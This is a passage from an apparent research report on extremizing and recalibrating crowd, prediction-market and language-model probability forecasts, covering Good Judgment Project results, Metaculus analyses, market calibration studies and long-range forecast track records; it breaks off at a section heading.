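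The superforecasters' habits make this plausible. In the second year they worked in teams and averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They also had little left to gain. Mellers and colleagues report that in a question's last week, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.07 (on the 0-to-2 scale), compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams and 0.26 for untrained people working alone.

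The large extremizing factors come from crowds of ordinary volunteers, most of whom did not talk to one another. An analyst who applies a factor of 2.5 to superforecasters who have discussed the question is using a number from a different kind of crowd.

People often credit superforecasters with results that belong to the whole project. Tetlock has said that the project was 25% to 30% more accurate than a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such evidence, first described the winning side of a similar comparison as superforecasters, but later changed this to the project's best-performing aggregation method. Part of the margin may therefore come from comparing a well-tuned formula with a market price, and applying the same formula to the analysts' forecasts might have closed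 some of the gap.

### Tests on held-out questions

Baron and colleagues chose each extremizing factor using the same 80 questions on which they measured the gain, so the factor was bound to look at least as good as no extremizing. The gain is probably only modestly exaggerated, because they fitted only one number each time, but the factor is less certain than it seems.

The researchers checked the factors by leaving out one question at a time and fitting again. The results varied by only 0.03 to 0.09, but this understates the uncertainty because the sets of questions were nearly identical. To estimate how much a factor would vary between independent sets, statisticians usually multiply this spread by the square root of one less than the number of questions, which is about 9 here. The experts' factor for the mean is then 2.43 plus or minus 0.45, and the other forecasters' is 3.08 plus or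 minus 0.8. All four factors are still clearly above 1, but the data cannot distinguish a factor of 2 from a factor of 3.

A stricter test came from another IARPA-funded project, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, which collected forecasts from volunteers on its own website. Its researchers used forecasts by 1,401 people on 176 resolved questions about whether something would happen by a certain date. They fitted a multiplier and a shift to 90% of the questions, scored the result on the remaining 10%, and repeated this until every question had been held out once.

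| Method | Brier score on held-out questions | Improvement on the plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| The same, with a separate correction for each person | 0.110 | 28.2% |

The improvement therefore held on questions not used in the fitting, though its size was uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the method in the first row ran from 9% to 35%. Correcting each forecaster separately added little. The method with one correction for everybody did better on 131 of the 176 questions, and the separate corrections had the better average only because they did much better on a few.

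The fitted values also show that extremizing was not the main source of the improvement. For the method in the third row, the multiplier was only 1.16 and the shift was −0.70, which together lower a forecast of 50% to 33% and one of 90% to 86%. The correction mostly reduces a tendency to expect too much change, which the researchers link to the fact that most of the events did not happen.

Extremizing from 50% can produce some of the same benefit by accident. Suppose a crowd gives each of a set of events a 30% chance, and 15% of them happen. Extremizing by a factor of 2 moves the forecast to about 15% and improves the score, whether the crowd was underconfident or expected too much change. But a 70% forecast should rise if the crowd was underconfident and fall if it expected too much change.

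Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues also tested their fitted methods on Good Judgment Project questions, holding out one question at a time. Recalibration again improved on averaging for people who had worked alone, but it sometimes added noise when the outcome was weeks away. The problem was worst for untrained teams, for whom they had the least data. They suspect overfitting, meaning that the correction learned accidental features of the old questions. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) also reports good calibration on held-out questions. Its model accounts for self-rated expertise and changes over time, and its data cover 166 events and more than 2,300 forecasters.

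### Surprising outcomes

The best factor depends heavily on how many outcomes surprise the crowd. If a crowd says p each time and the events happen with frequency q, extremizing works best when it turns p into q, so the best factor is

$$a = \frac{\log\frac{q}{1-q}}{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If a crowd says 70% on each of 20 questions and 18 of the events happen, the best extremizing factor is 2.6. The best factor is 1.6 if 16 happen, 1 (no adjustment) if 14 happen, and 0.7 if 13 happen. A difference of five outcomes therefore changes the best adjustment from a strong push toward certainty to a pull toward 50%.

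It therefore matters which questions the researchers left out. Baron and colleagues dropped one question because it was "clearly a near miss", and another because it seemed misleading and the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Both decisions may have been justified, but the researchers made them after the outcomes were known. Extremizing would have worsened the score on the second question, and probably on the first too.

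A rough calculation suggests that omitting the two questions did not create the gain. Suppose the crowd gave the near miss a 15% chance and it happened, and gave the misleading question a 60% chance and it did not happen. Extremizing by a factor of 2.43 would have worsened the Brier score by 0.25 on the near miss and 0.17 on the misleading question. Averaged over about 80 questions, the loss is 0.005, or 0.010 if the researchers used the 0-to-2 version of the score. The gain for the experts' mean was 0.039, so most of it would have remained. The loss on the near miss would be much larger under the log score, because the extremized forecast would have been 1.5% for something that happened.

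Mellers and colleagues describe a first-year question with a surprising outcome. It asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which matched the historical frequency, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved "yes". Trained teams, who were usually the better forecasters, scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31. The teams had forecast as good forecasters should, but scored worse because they were more confident.

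### A flaw in the scoring rule

IARPA's scoring rule may also have favoured some forecasts that were too high. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) explains that the rule was not proper because it averaged each question's Brier score over the days the question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened.

The paper gives the example of an event that has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and cannot happen afterwards. If it happens, the forecaster's score comes only from the first half. If it does not, she can say 0% throughout the second half, and those perfect days halve her average error. Suppose she says p in the first half. Her expected score is roughly

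$$0.6\,(1-p)^2 + 0.4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,p^2$$

The expected score is lowest, at 0.150, for a forecast of p = 75%. An honest forecast of 60% gets 0.168. Under a proper rule, the honest forecast would have scored better, with 0.240 against 0.2625.

The flaw rewards higher forecasts, so it can exaggerate the benefit of extremizing only above 50%, where extremizing also raises forecasts, such as from 60% to 75%. Below 50%, extremizing lowers forecasts, so the flaw hides some of the benefit. If the chance in the first half is 30%, for example, the best forecast under the flawed rule is 46%, whereas extremizing with a factor of 2.43 gives 11%. The paper argues that the project would have won even if exploiting the rule had given it an advantage of 10% to 20%. By Good Judgment's own account, the median superforecaster forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team's.

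### Whether the gains were luck

An expert told Kokotajlo in an interview that, according to more recent data, the success of extremizing in the tournament was a fluke. Kokotajlo does not name the expert or give the data, but he does give a reason to take the claim seriously, which is that extremizing should usually bring small gains and occasionally large losses. A tournament with few large surprises would then make it look better than it is.

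Extremizing confident forecasts can improve their score by chance, even when the original forecasts were well calibrated. Suppose a crowd forecasts 90% on each of 80 independent questions, and 90% is the true probability for each. If an analyst raises every forecast to 95%, the extremized forecasts still have an 18% chance of a better total Brier score than the originals.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the factors that Baron and colleagues found. A factor of 2.43 moves 70% to 89%, which helps only if the events happen more than 79% of the time. If 70% was correct, the chance of events happening that often across 80 independent questions is about 3%. The real questions had many different forecasts and were not fully independent. For example, several questions about the euro crisis could depend on the same decision, and 80 questions would then provide less evidence than 80 independent ones.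 This makes a lucky result more likely than 3%, but luck is probably not the best explanation for a gain of 20% or more.

The held-out tests are stronger evidence against the fluke theory, since they showed gains for volunteers working alone on two websites, but they do not rule it out. Both sets of questions came from the same IARPA programme, and in each test the analysts fitted the correction to questions from the whole period. A correction tested on a 2011 question could therefore reflect outcomes from later years, which a forecaster in 2011 could not have known.

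## Do fitted corrections keep working at a later time or on another subject?

Correcting a forecast that is still open is harder than testing corrections on IARPA's questions, as researchers have done, because the crowd, period and subject may all differ from those of the questions used to fit the correction factor. Public forecasting sites have recorded outcomes on many subjects for about a decade, and their records show how much each of these differences matters.

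### A factor carried over to Metaculus

In 2021, a forecasting researcher and a critic of extremizing each tested the method on resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The researcher used 899 questions and the critic used 847. Both averaged the forecasters' log odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and then extremized the average away from 50%.

| Extremizing factor | Brier score | Log score |
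|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| 1.55, the best fit to these questions | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| About 1.7, from Neyman and Roughgarden's formula | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The last row is the critic's, and the plain average had the same scores in both comparisons.

An extremizing factor of 2.5 is in the middle of the range that Satopää, Baron and colleagues found in the Good Judgment Project's data. On Metaculus, it barely improved the Brier score and made the log score worse than no extremizing. A few confident forecasts that turn out wrong are enough to do this. If a crowd says 5%, a factor of 2.5 lowers the forecast to 0.06%. The log score then improves by 0.05 if the event does not happen and worsens by 4.4 if it does, so one such miss cancels the gain from 86 questions where the event did not happen.

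The smaller factors did better. The researcher chose 1.55 because it gave roughly the best log score on these same questions, so it was bound to do well. The factor of about 1.7 is a fairer test, because nobody fitted it to Metaculus. Four fifths of the questions drew between 34 and 188 forecasters, and Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives 1.70 to 1.73 for groups of that size. Their theorem does not cover log odds, so it does not explain why this factor worked here, but the factor did as well as 1.55.

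But extremizing cut the Brier score by only about 4%, compared with 9% to 29% in Baron and colleagues' tests. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped much more, lowering the plain average's score from 0.130 to 0.116 before extremizing.

### The 36% pivot

The researcher got the best score by moving the extremizing pivot from 50% to 36%, the share of resolved questions that had ended in "yes". This lowered the Brier score to 0.106 and the log score to 0.340. But the 36% comes from the same outcomes used for scoring, and nobody could have known it when the early questions were open.

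The researcher acknowledged this and checked whether the rate had been stable by resampling 995 resolved questions 100,000 times and by tracking the rate as more questions resolved. Both checks gave weak evidence that it had been. Resampling shows how precisely the old questions measure the old rate, here to within about 2.5 percentage points, but not whether Metaculus will keep asking the same mix of questions. If it began to ask mostly about distant technological milestones, the rate might be very different, and an analyst would learn the new rate only after those questions resolved.

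The result is also hard to reconcile with what the critic found in the same data. A pivot of 36% makes every forecast higher than a pivot of 50% would, and turns a 50% forecast into 60%. Yet the critic found that Metaculus forecasters had expected "yes" too often, and that a type of average leaning slightly toward "no" improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.114. The findings could both be right if extremizing from 50% pushes low forecasts down too far and the 36% pivot brings some of them back up. Someone would have to check this question by question before relying on the 0.106.

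Neyman, who saw a draft of the analysis, thought it was unclear what a prior would mean for questions like these and argued that the factor should ultimately come from data.

### A crowd that changed

The critic mainly objected that the gains were in the past. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. The critic suspected that the average forecaster had become more skilled, or that having more forecasters had improved the average forecast.

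If so, a factor fitted to the early questions would overshoot on later ones. A factor of 1.55 moves an 80% forecast to 90%. If the crowd has learned to say 80% only when 80% is right, that move worsens the Brier score by 0.009 on average, nearly twice the average improvement per question from extremizing over the whole data set.

*Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* also examines Metaculus, sorting forecasts into groups five percentage points wide and comparing each group with the share of questions that resolved "yes". Forecasters overestimated the probability of very unlikely events and underestimated the probability of nearly certain ones, as prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk, would predict. Extremizing corrects this kind of error. The error might persist if it has a psychological cause, but the drop from 22% to 4% suggests that this crowd, at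 least, could mostly overcome it.

The researcher replied that a community's confidence should change gradually, so an analyst could keep refitting the factor to the last 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next 100. A factor of 1.5 had also improved the scores on the latest 330 questions. The researcher estimated about a 70% chance that a refitted factor would beat the plain average over the next 100 questions.

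When the critic ran this procedure on the past data, the refitted factor, the plain average of log odds and the median performed almost identically over the last 200 questions or so. The refitted factor was slightly better, and the critic offered to bet against it at the researcher's odds.

Neither result could have settled the argument. Suppose a calibrated crowd says 80% on 100 independent questions. On average 80 of the events happen, but chance alone will often make it 84 or 76. The best-fitting extremizing factor is 1.2 after 84 and 0.83 after 76, so chance would decide whether the analyst extremized the next 100 forecasts or pulled them toward 50%. The comparison of scores is also noisy. With forecasts like these, the difference in average Brier score between a factor of 1.55 and no extremizing has a standard error of about 0.008 over 100 questions and 0.005 over 200, and the two people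 were arguing about a gain of 0.005.

The success of 1.5 on the latest 330 questions is also weaker evidence than it looks. For an 80% forecast, a factor of 1.5 gets a better Brier score than no extremizing whenever the best factor is above 1.22, so it can score better even when the correction is more than twice as strong as the crowd needs.

They also disagreed about whether there was any reason to expect underconfidence to return. The researcher cited the long academic record of extremizing and the argument that forecasters hold different evidence. The critic thought this argument applied mainly when people could not see one another's forecasts. Metaculus shows its users the community's forecast, so their evidence overlaps more, and a betting market's price is public.

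Another fitted correction on Metaculus seems to have lost its advantage. In the critic's comparison, the site's own forecast, which weighted users by track record, had a Brier score of 0.110 over 722 questions, against 0.121 for the recency-weighted median over 847. The question sets differ, so the advantage may have been smaller than 0.011, and the critic noted that it had not lasted on more recent questions.

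### A million resolved forecasts

In October 2026 Justin Dickerson, Hila Shinitzky, Michael Gilead and colleagues, a team led from Tel Aviv University, published a much larger study of calibration in the journal *PNAS*. They analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets. People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and play money on Manifold. They trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The data cover ten years, twelve subjects and horizons from hours to years.

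*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. Fitting one multiplier and one shift to the whole collection would therefore give a multiplier close to 1 and a shift close to 0, so a typical forecast on these platforms needs almost no correction. This multiplier is far below the factors of 2 and 3 that suited volunteers in 2011, which fits the critic's suspicion that public forecasts need less extremizing.

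The abstract of the study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration appears early, when there is little information, and persists across platforms and subjects despite systematic biases. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy then improved mainly because participants got better at telling events that would happen from those that would not.

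According to the same article, the platforms overestimated the chances of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events connected with elections. Such errors can cancel in an overall average. Suppose half of a set of forecasts concern wars and half concern elections, and every forecast is 30%. If 20% of the war events and 40% of the election events happen, then 30% of all the events happen and the set looks perfectly calibrated. A correction fitted to the whole set would change nothing and leave each half wrong by ten percentage points.

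The technology result is the most relevant to forecasts of transformative AI, and it does not support extremizing away from 50%. As with the volunteers who expected too much change, extremizing would help only for forecasts below 50%. A factor of 1.55 raises a 70% forecast to 79%, and if technology events given 70% happen 60% of the time, the error grows from 10 percentage points to 19. The bias was also measured on technology questions that resolved within the study's ten years, so it is evidence about how people forecast product launches and deadlines, and only indirectly about how they forecast a technology that nobody has built.

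A forecast can be calibrated and still useless, so *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) compares the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets did consistently better than everything except sports betting odds. In geopolitics, they also beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. The prices on these platforms therefore carry information, and an analyst needs a good reason to change them.

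Decker's results give an analyst no basis for extremizing thinly traded questions more than busy ones. He found no systematic tendency for busier markets to be more accurate, but popular questions may also be harder or easier to forecast, so he looked for markets that had received extra money by luck. Someone who wins a bet on an election tends to bet part of the winnings on other subjects they already follow, such as New York weather or a basketball team. When the election was close to a coin toss, chance decided which of those markets got the money. In the short run, the extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker thinks traders may still invest in better forecasts when they expect a market to grow, which his test could not detect.

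### Moving a factor between subjects

On both Kalshi and Polymarket, the prices of political contracts have been too close to 50%. The factor that would have corrected them averaged 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket. Prices on weather and entertainment were too extreme, so their best factors were below 1. The best factor for politics varied from 0.93 to 1.83 depending on the time left until a contract resolved. Differences between subjects accounted for 14.6% of the variation in these factors, and differences in how each subject's factor changed with time to resolution accounted for another 26%.

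From these numbers we can calculate what would happen if an analyst fitted a factor to Kalshi's political contracts and used it on another subject. Extremizing by 1.64 moves a price of 20% to 9.3%. The table gives the average effect on the Brier score when the new subject has a different best factor. The last two rows are illustrations, one for a subject with calibrated prices and one for a subject with slightly too extreme prices.

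| Best factor for the new subject | What a price of 20% should become | Change in Brier score from using 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 (Kalshi politics) | 9.3% | 0.0114 better |
| 1.31 (Polymarket politics) | 14.0% | 0.0014 better |
| 1.00 | 20.0% | 0.0114 worse |
| 0.90 | 22.3% | 0.0163 worse |

For a 20% price, Kalshi's factor of 1.64 improves the Brier score on a new subject only if that subject's own best factor is above 1.27, and improves the log score only if it is above 1.30. It would therefore barely have improved the scores on Polymarket's political contracts, which cover the same subject on a different site. On prices that are already calibrated, it worsens the scores as much as it improves them on Kalshi's own political contracts.

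An analyst also has to decide which kind of error to correct. If election events happen more often than the prices imply, as the *PNAS* study found, every forecast should be shifted up. If political prices are too close to 50%, their log odds should be multiplied by a factor above 1. Both corrections raise the forecasts for favourites, but the shift raises long shots while the multiplier lowers them. For a candidate at 20%, a shift of 0.29 in log odds would raise the forecast to 25%, while a factor of 1.64 would lower it to 9%. Both errors could exist at once, in different contracts or at different times before the vote, and an analyst who fits only one correction would then get some candidates wrong.

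A shift carries over to another subject as poorly as a factor does. Suppose election events given a 20% chance happen 25% of the time, and technology events given a 20% chance happen 15% of the time. A shift that corrects the election forecasts would raise the technology forecasts to 25%, doubling their error from five percentage points to ten and quadrupling the part of their Brier score that comes from miscalibration.

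People disagree about how well political markets perform. A Vanderbilt University study, reported by DL News, scored every political market on Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket during the last five weeks of the 2024 US election and found that they struggled to price the election efficiently. A Kalshi spokesman replied that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". Whoever is right, five weeks of one campaign is a poor basis for fitting a correction. Hundreds of contracts can depend on the same result, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

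Corrections are also hard to fit for subjects with few past outcomes. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that researchers question how well markets forecast disease outbreaks. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, a Polymarket price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. By the time the article appeared, the price had fallen to 5%. Extremizing the early price by Kalshi's political factor would have given 8.5%, much nearer to the later price. This doesn't show that the factor worked, because a fall in price after the first alarm is not an outcome. Even if no pandemic follows, that single result would be very weak evidence about whether the right number in May was 19%, 8.5% or 1%. Pandemic declarations are so rare that it would take decades to collect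 enough of them to fit a factor.

Markets also combine evidence differently from surveys. In October 2025, bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader Maria Corina Machado surged hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Norwegian officials investigated. If a few traders knew the result, the price already reflected their confidence because they had put money behind it. An average of equally weighted forecasts would have diluted that confidence. Extremizing such a price would correct for caution the traders had not shown.

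Market errors may also fade once people know about them. If traders learn that technology contracts are overpriced, they can profit by betting against them, and their bets push the prices down. An analyst who then applied last year's correction would correct the same error twice. The fading may be slow, though, because betting on a distant event ties up money for a long time.

### Correcting language models

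Language models can answer thousands of questions at almost no cost, so an analyst can collect enough resolved forecasts to fit a correction much faster than with human forecasters. The models also have errors of their own, such as hedging toward 50%, which Alur and colleagues counter with Platt scaling.

An earlier generation of models had a different bias. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* collected 1,007 forecasts from twelve models on 31 questions. The forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 99.5%, with a median of 60% and a mean of 57%, but only 14 of the questions (45%) resolved "yes". Moving a 57% forecast to 45% takes a shift of about −0.5 in log odds. Extremizing is the usual correction for hedging, but extremizing that forecast away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 would raise it to 61% and worsen the crowd's lean toward "yes".

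The size of that lean is uncertain because the models' thousand forecasts all cover the same 31 questions, so a shift of −0.5 fitted to this set would be based on only 31 outcomes. If the true rate of "yes" for such questions were 57%, there would be roughly a one in eight chance of seeing 14 or fewer "yes" outcomes among the 31.

Developers also replace models far more quickly than a crowd changes its habits. During the study's data collection, Google switched the model behind its Bard chatbot, and the researchers had to stop collecting Bard's answers to keep the data consistent. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the first four quarters of Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots, the biggest difference between bots was whether they used a frontier model. Simple bots that asked such a model once finished in the top five. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 developers who answered a survey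 were using a frontier model. A developer who switches a bot to a better model gains accuracy but loses the record that justified the old correction, and the new model's forecasts may be less hedged or may be biased in another direction.

The same synthesis gives a reason to distrust corrections that have only been backtested, meaning tested on questions whose answers were already known. Some developers have reported that their bots match the best human forecasters, but most of them used backtests, and tests on large numbers of live questions have not reliably reproduced the results. Backtests can overstate a bot's accuracy if its model learned about the event in training or if its searches turn up later news. A bot that has partly seen the answers will also look underconfident, because events it rates 70% likely will happen more than 70% of the time, and the analyst will fit an extremizing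 factor that is too large. On live questions, without the leaked answers, that factor would exaggerate the bot's ordinary mistakes.

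## What is known about forecasts that look years or decades ahead?

A forecast of transformative AI by 2045 has a long horizon and concerns an unprecedented event, but a question can have only one of these problems. "Will Brazil test a nuclear weapon within 25 years?" has a long horizon, but several countries had already tested one. "Will an AI system do something next month that no system has ever done?" concerns an unprecedented event that can be checked soon. Nearly all the scored long-range forecasts concern events with precedents, so they provide evidence about long horizons but little evidence about novelty.

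### Market prices far from resolution

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the best extremizing factor for politics changed with the time left until a contract resolved. Page and Clemen (2013) offer an explanation in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* They analysed about 513,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online prediction market. Most markets stayed open for more than a month, and the longest for 649 days. Many markets depended on the same result, such as one election, so the researchers grouped them into 597 independent competitions.

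Market prices were too close to 50%. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the corresponding rates were 10.9% and 92.8%. Correcting these prices requires extremizing factors between 1.2 and 1.8. The bias was larger when more than 100 days remained.

Page and Clemen trace it to the cost of tying up money. A buyer pays the price p now and receives 1 at the end if the event happens. Suppose traders value money at the end 1/b as much as money today, where b is above 1 and grows with the wait. Someone who gives the event probability q buys only if

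$$\frac{q}{b} > p \quad\text{so}\quad q > pb$$

A seller puts up 1 − p and receives 1 if the event does not happen, so she sells only if her probability q is below 1 − (1 − p)b. With a price of 80% and b = 1.1, traders buy only if they believe the chance is above 88% and sell only if they believe it is below 78%. Those in between stay out. This range extends eight points above the price but only two below it, so if traders' beliefs form a single peak around their median, more buyers than sellers leave and the price falls toward 50%. Prices below 50% rise toward 50% for the same reason.

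Over ten years the effect would be large. At an interest rate of 5% a year, b is 1.63, so someone certain that an event will happen would pay at most 61 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it does, and someone certain that it won't would refuse to sell for less than 39 cents. Real markets are not this extreme. Page and Clemen saw trades above 95 cents on contracts with a year or more to run, and suspect that some of those traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

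They also checked whether the bias lasted. In the later half of the markets, a trader who bought everything above 50% and sold everything below it would have earned 9.55% on average. But a discount rate of 25% would have cancelled this profit, which may be why traders had not removed the bias by betting against it. The evidence on other markets is less uniform. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, calls the findings on market calibration broadly positive but mixed.

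An analyst should not apply a factor fitted to distant market prices to a survey, because someone who answers a questionnaire about 2045 ties up no money and never faces the cost that the factor corrects for. Even between markets, the right factor depends on interest rates and on whether the site pays interest on committed money (Intrade did so only on balances above $20,000). The analyst also cannot extend the trend to longer horizons. Page and Clemen's fitted curve implies a factor of about 1.3 at 100 days and very roughly 1.9 at a year, but the factor becomes infinite at 880 days.

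### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Forecasts from people with no money at stake are rarer at these horizons. Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject or, in 1997, written about it. They chose subjects that change slowly but not too rarely, to give long-range forecasting what they call "a sporting chance".

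The table compares average Brier scores with those of a forecast that always gives the true frequency for that horizon. This is a demanding benchmark because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Subject | Horizon | Share that happened | True-frequency forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
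| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores worsened as the horizon lengthened, partly because more events happen in a longer window, so there is more to get wrong. Comparing forecasts with the benchmark allows for this. On borders, forecasters beat the benchmark by about a third at five and ten years but only by about an eighth at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still half the benchmark's at 25 years. Experts had given countries that tested within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts. Expertise made no significant difference on borders.

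The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated when the researchers pooled all three horizons, with a typical gap of about five percentage points between the stated probability and the actual frequency. But at 25 years, forecasters overestimated nuclear proliferation by about six points and underestimated border changes by about three. Most of the forecasts were well below 50%, so extremizing from 50% would have lowered the average forecast in both cases, reducing the error on proliferation and increasing the error on border changes. Higher forecasts would have been risky to extremize too. When non-experts put the chance of a nuclear test above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for experts.

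Tetlock and colleagues also tried the regularized Bayesian aggregator, which did well on the Good Judgment Project's questions. They gave it the true frequencies as its pivot, which no analyst would have in a real forecast. It beat the plain average at 5 and 10 years but was slightly worse at 25. They suggest that forecasters' specialised knowledge stops helping somewhere after ten years, so their remaining disagreement is mostly noise. A slight edge on so few questions is weak evidence, though it fits the Good Judgment Project's results, in which the gain from combining information was already shrinking two months before the outcome.

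Long horizons also bring an error that extremizing does not address. If an event has a constant 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening within 25 years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 67\%$$

Most people whose five-year forecasts were 10% or more raised them more slowly over time than a constant risk would imply. Someone who said 20% for five years and 40% for 25 years might have needed a higher 25-year forecast, but extremizing it away from 50% by a factor of 2 lowers it to 31%. Whether the slow rise is a mistake depends on whether the risk is constant. For nuclear weapons, the slow rise seems to have helped, since the 25-year forecasts were still too high.

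One of the 1997 questions, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, was closer to an unprecedented event, because nobody had done so since 1945. The proliferation experts put the chance at 5% over the next ten years, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, and the experts got the better log score on the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.09 against 0.21. If one had been used by 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with the experts scoring 3.21 and the others 2.63. Twenty-five years without an attack is compatible with either group's forecasts.

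### Forecasts of technology

Technology has a longer record of dated predictions, but their accuracy depends heavily on what the assessors counted as right.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, drawn from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. They counted it as existing if someone had built and qualified a working system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Information technologies such as sensors and command systems scored 0.87, while weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65.

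Some of the statements contradict one another. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another predicted that no ground or air platform would carry one. An analyst would want to combine such conflicting forecasts into a probability, but Kott and Perconti scored each statement separately. They allowed partial credit, though they rated 71 of the 81 statements either entirely true or not true at all. They also removed the qualifiers, so "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". This made the statements easier to judge but removed the only information about how sure the forecasters had been.

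Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test, which Kott and Perconti describe. They counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 was correct only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years passed, as did 14% of those that looked further ahead. If the event predicted for 2020 had come in 2010, the forecast would have failed this test but passed Kott and Perconti's, so the gap between 14% and 76% doesn't show who forecast better.

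Fye and colleagues found that when forecasts got the timing wrong, they were too early as often as too late. An analyst therefore has no general reason to shift predicted technology dates consistently earlier or later. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

An older set of forecasts expressed confidence in words. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, though about 80% of those in computing and communications were right. If "very likely" meant 90%, the best extremizing factor even for computing and communications would have been 0.63, which pulls forecasts toward 50%. No positive factor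 could have matched the success rate for the whole list, because none can move a 90% forecast below 50%.

| Forecasts | Horizon | Test | Share right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations, 1967 | 33 years | Panel judged them good and timely | Under 50% | "Very likely" for all |
| 18 mental-health scenarios, 1981 | 30 years | Happened or not, as predicted | 72% | Yes or no only |
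| Fye and colleagues, long-term group | 11 years or more | Happened near the predicted year | 14% | A date only |
| Kott and Perconti, 1991–2000 | 20–30 years | Working system exists | 76% | Removed before scoring |

None of these sets contains numerical probabilities, so nobody can calculate a calibration curve or an extremizing factor from them. They also all leave out technologies that arrived without any of their forecasters predicting them. Kott and Perconti consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction.

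A larger collection of forecasts would not necessarily help. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* draws on that work and concludes that we can learn little from past exercises, because the forecasts are often vague or hard to check and rarely state a degree of confidence. For example, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was close to the actual figure of just over 6.1 billion, but we cannot tell from it how surprised its makers would have been by 7 billion.

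Forecasters now attach probabilities to their predictions more often. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that the predictions Open Philanthropy's staff make when investigating grants were no less accurate at longer horizons. This comparison can mislead if the long-range questions were easier. Tetlock and colleagues, by contrast, asked about the same countries at every horizon. Metaculus has run a tournament on 30 statistics, including world population and the number of objects launched into space, with horizons of about 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years. Only the values for 2023 and 2025 have come due. Its professional forecasters expected 4,300 objects to be launched in 2025, and the count was about 4,500. That was a good three-year forecast, but it doesn't test the forecasts for later years.

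### What thirty outcomes can show

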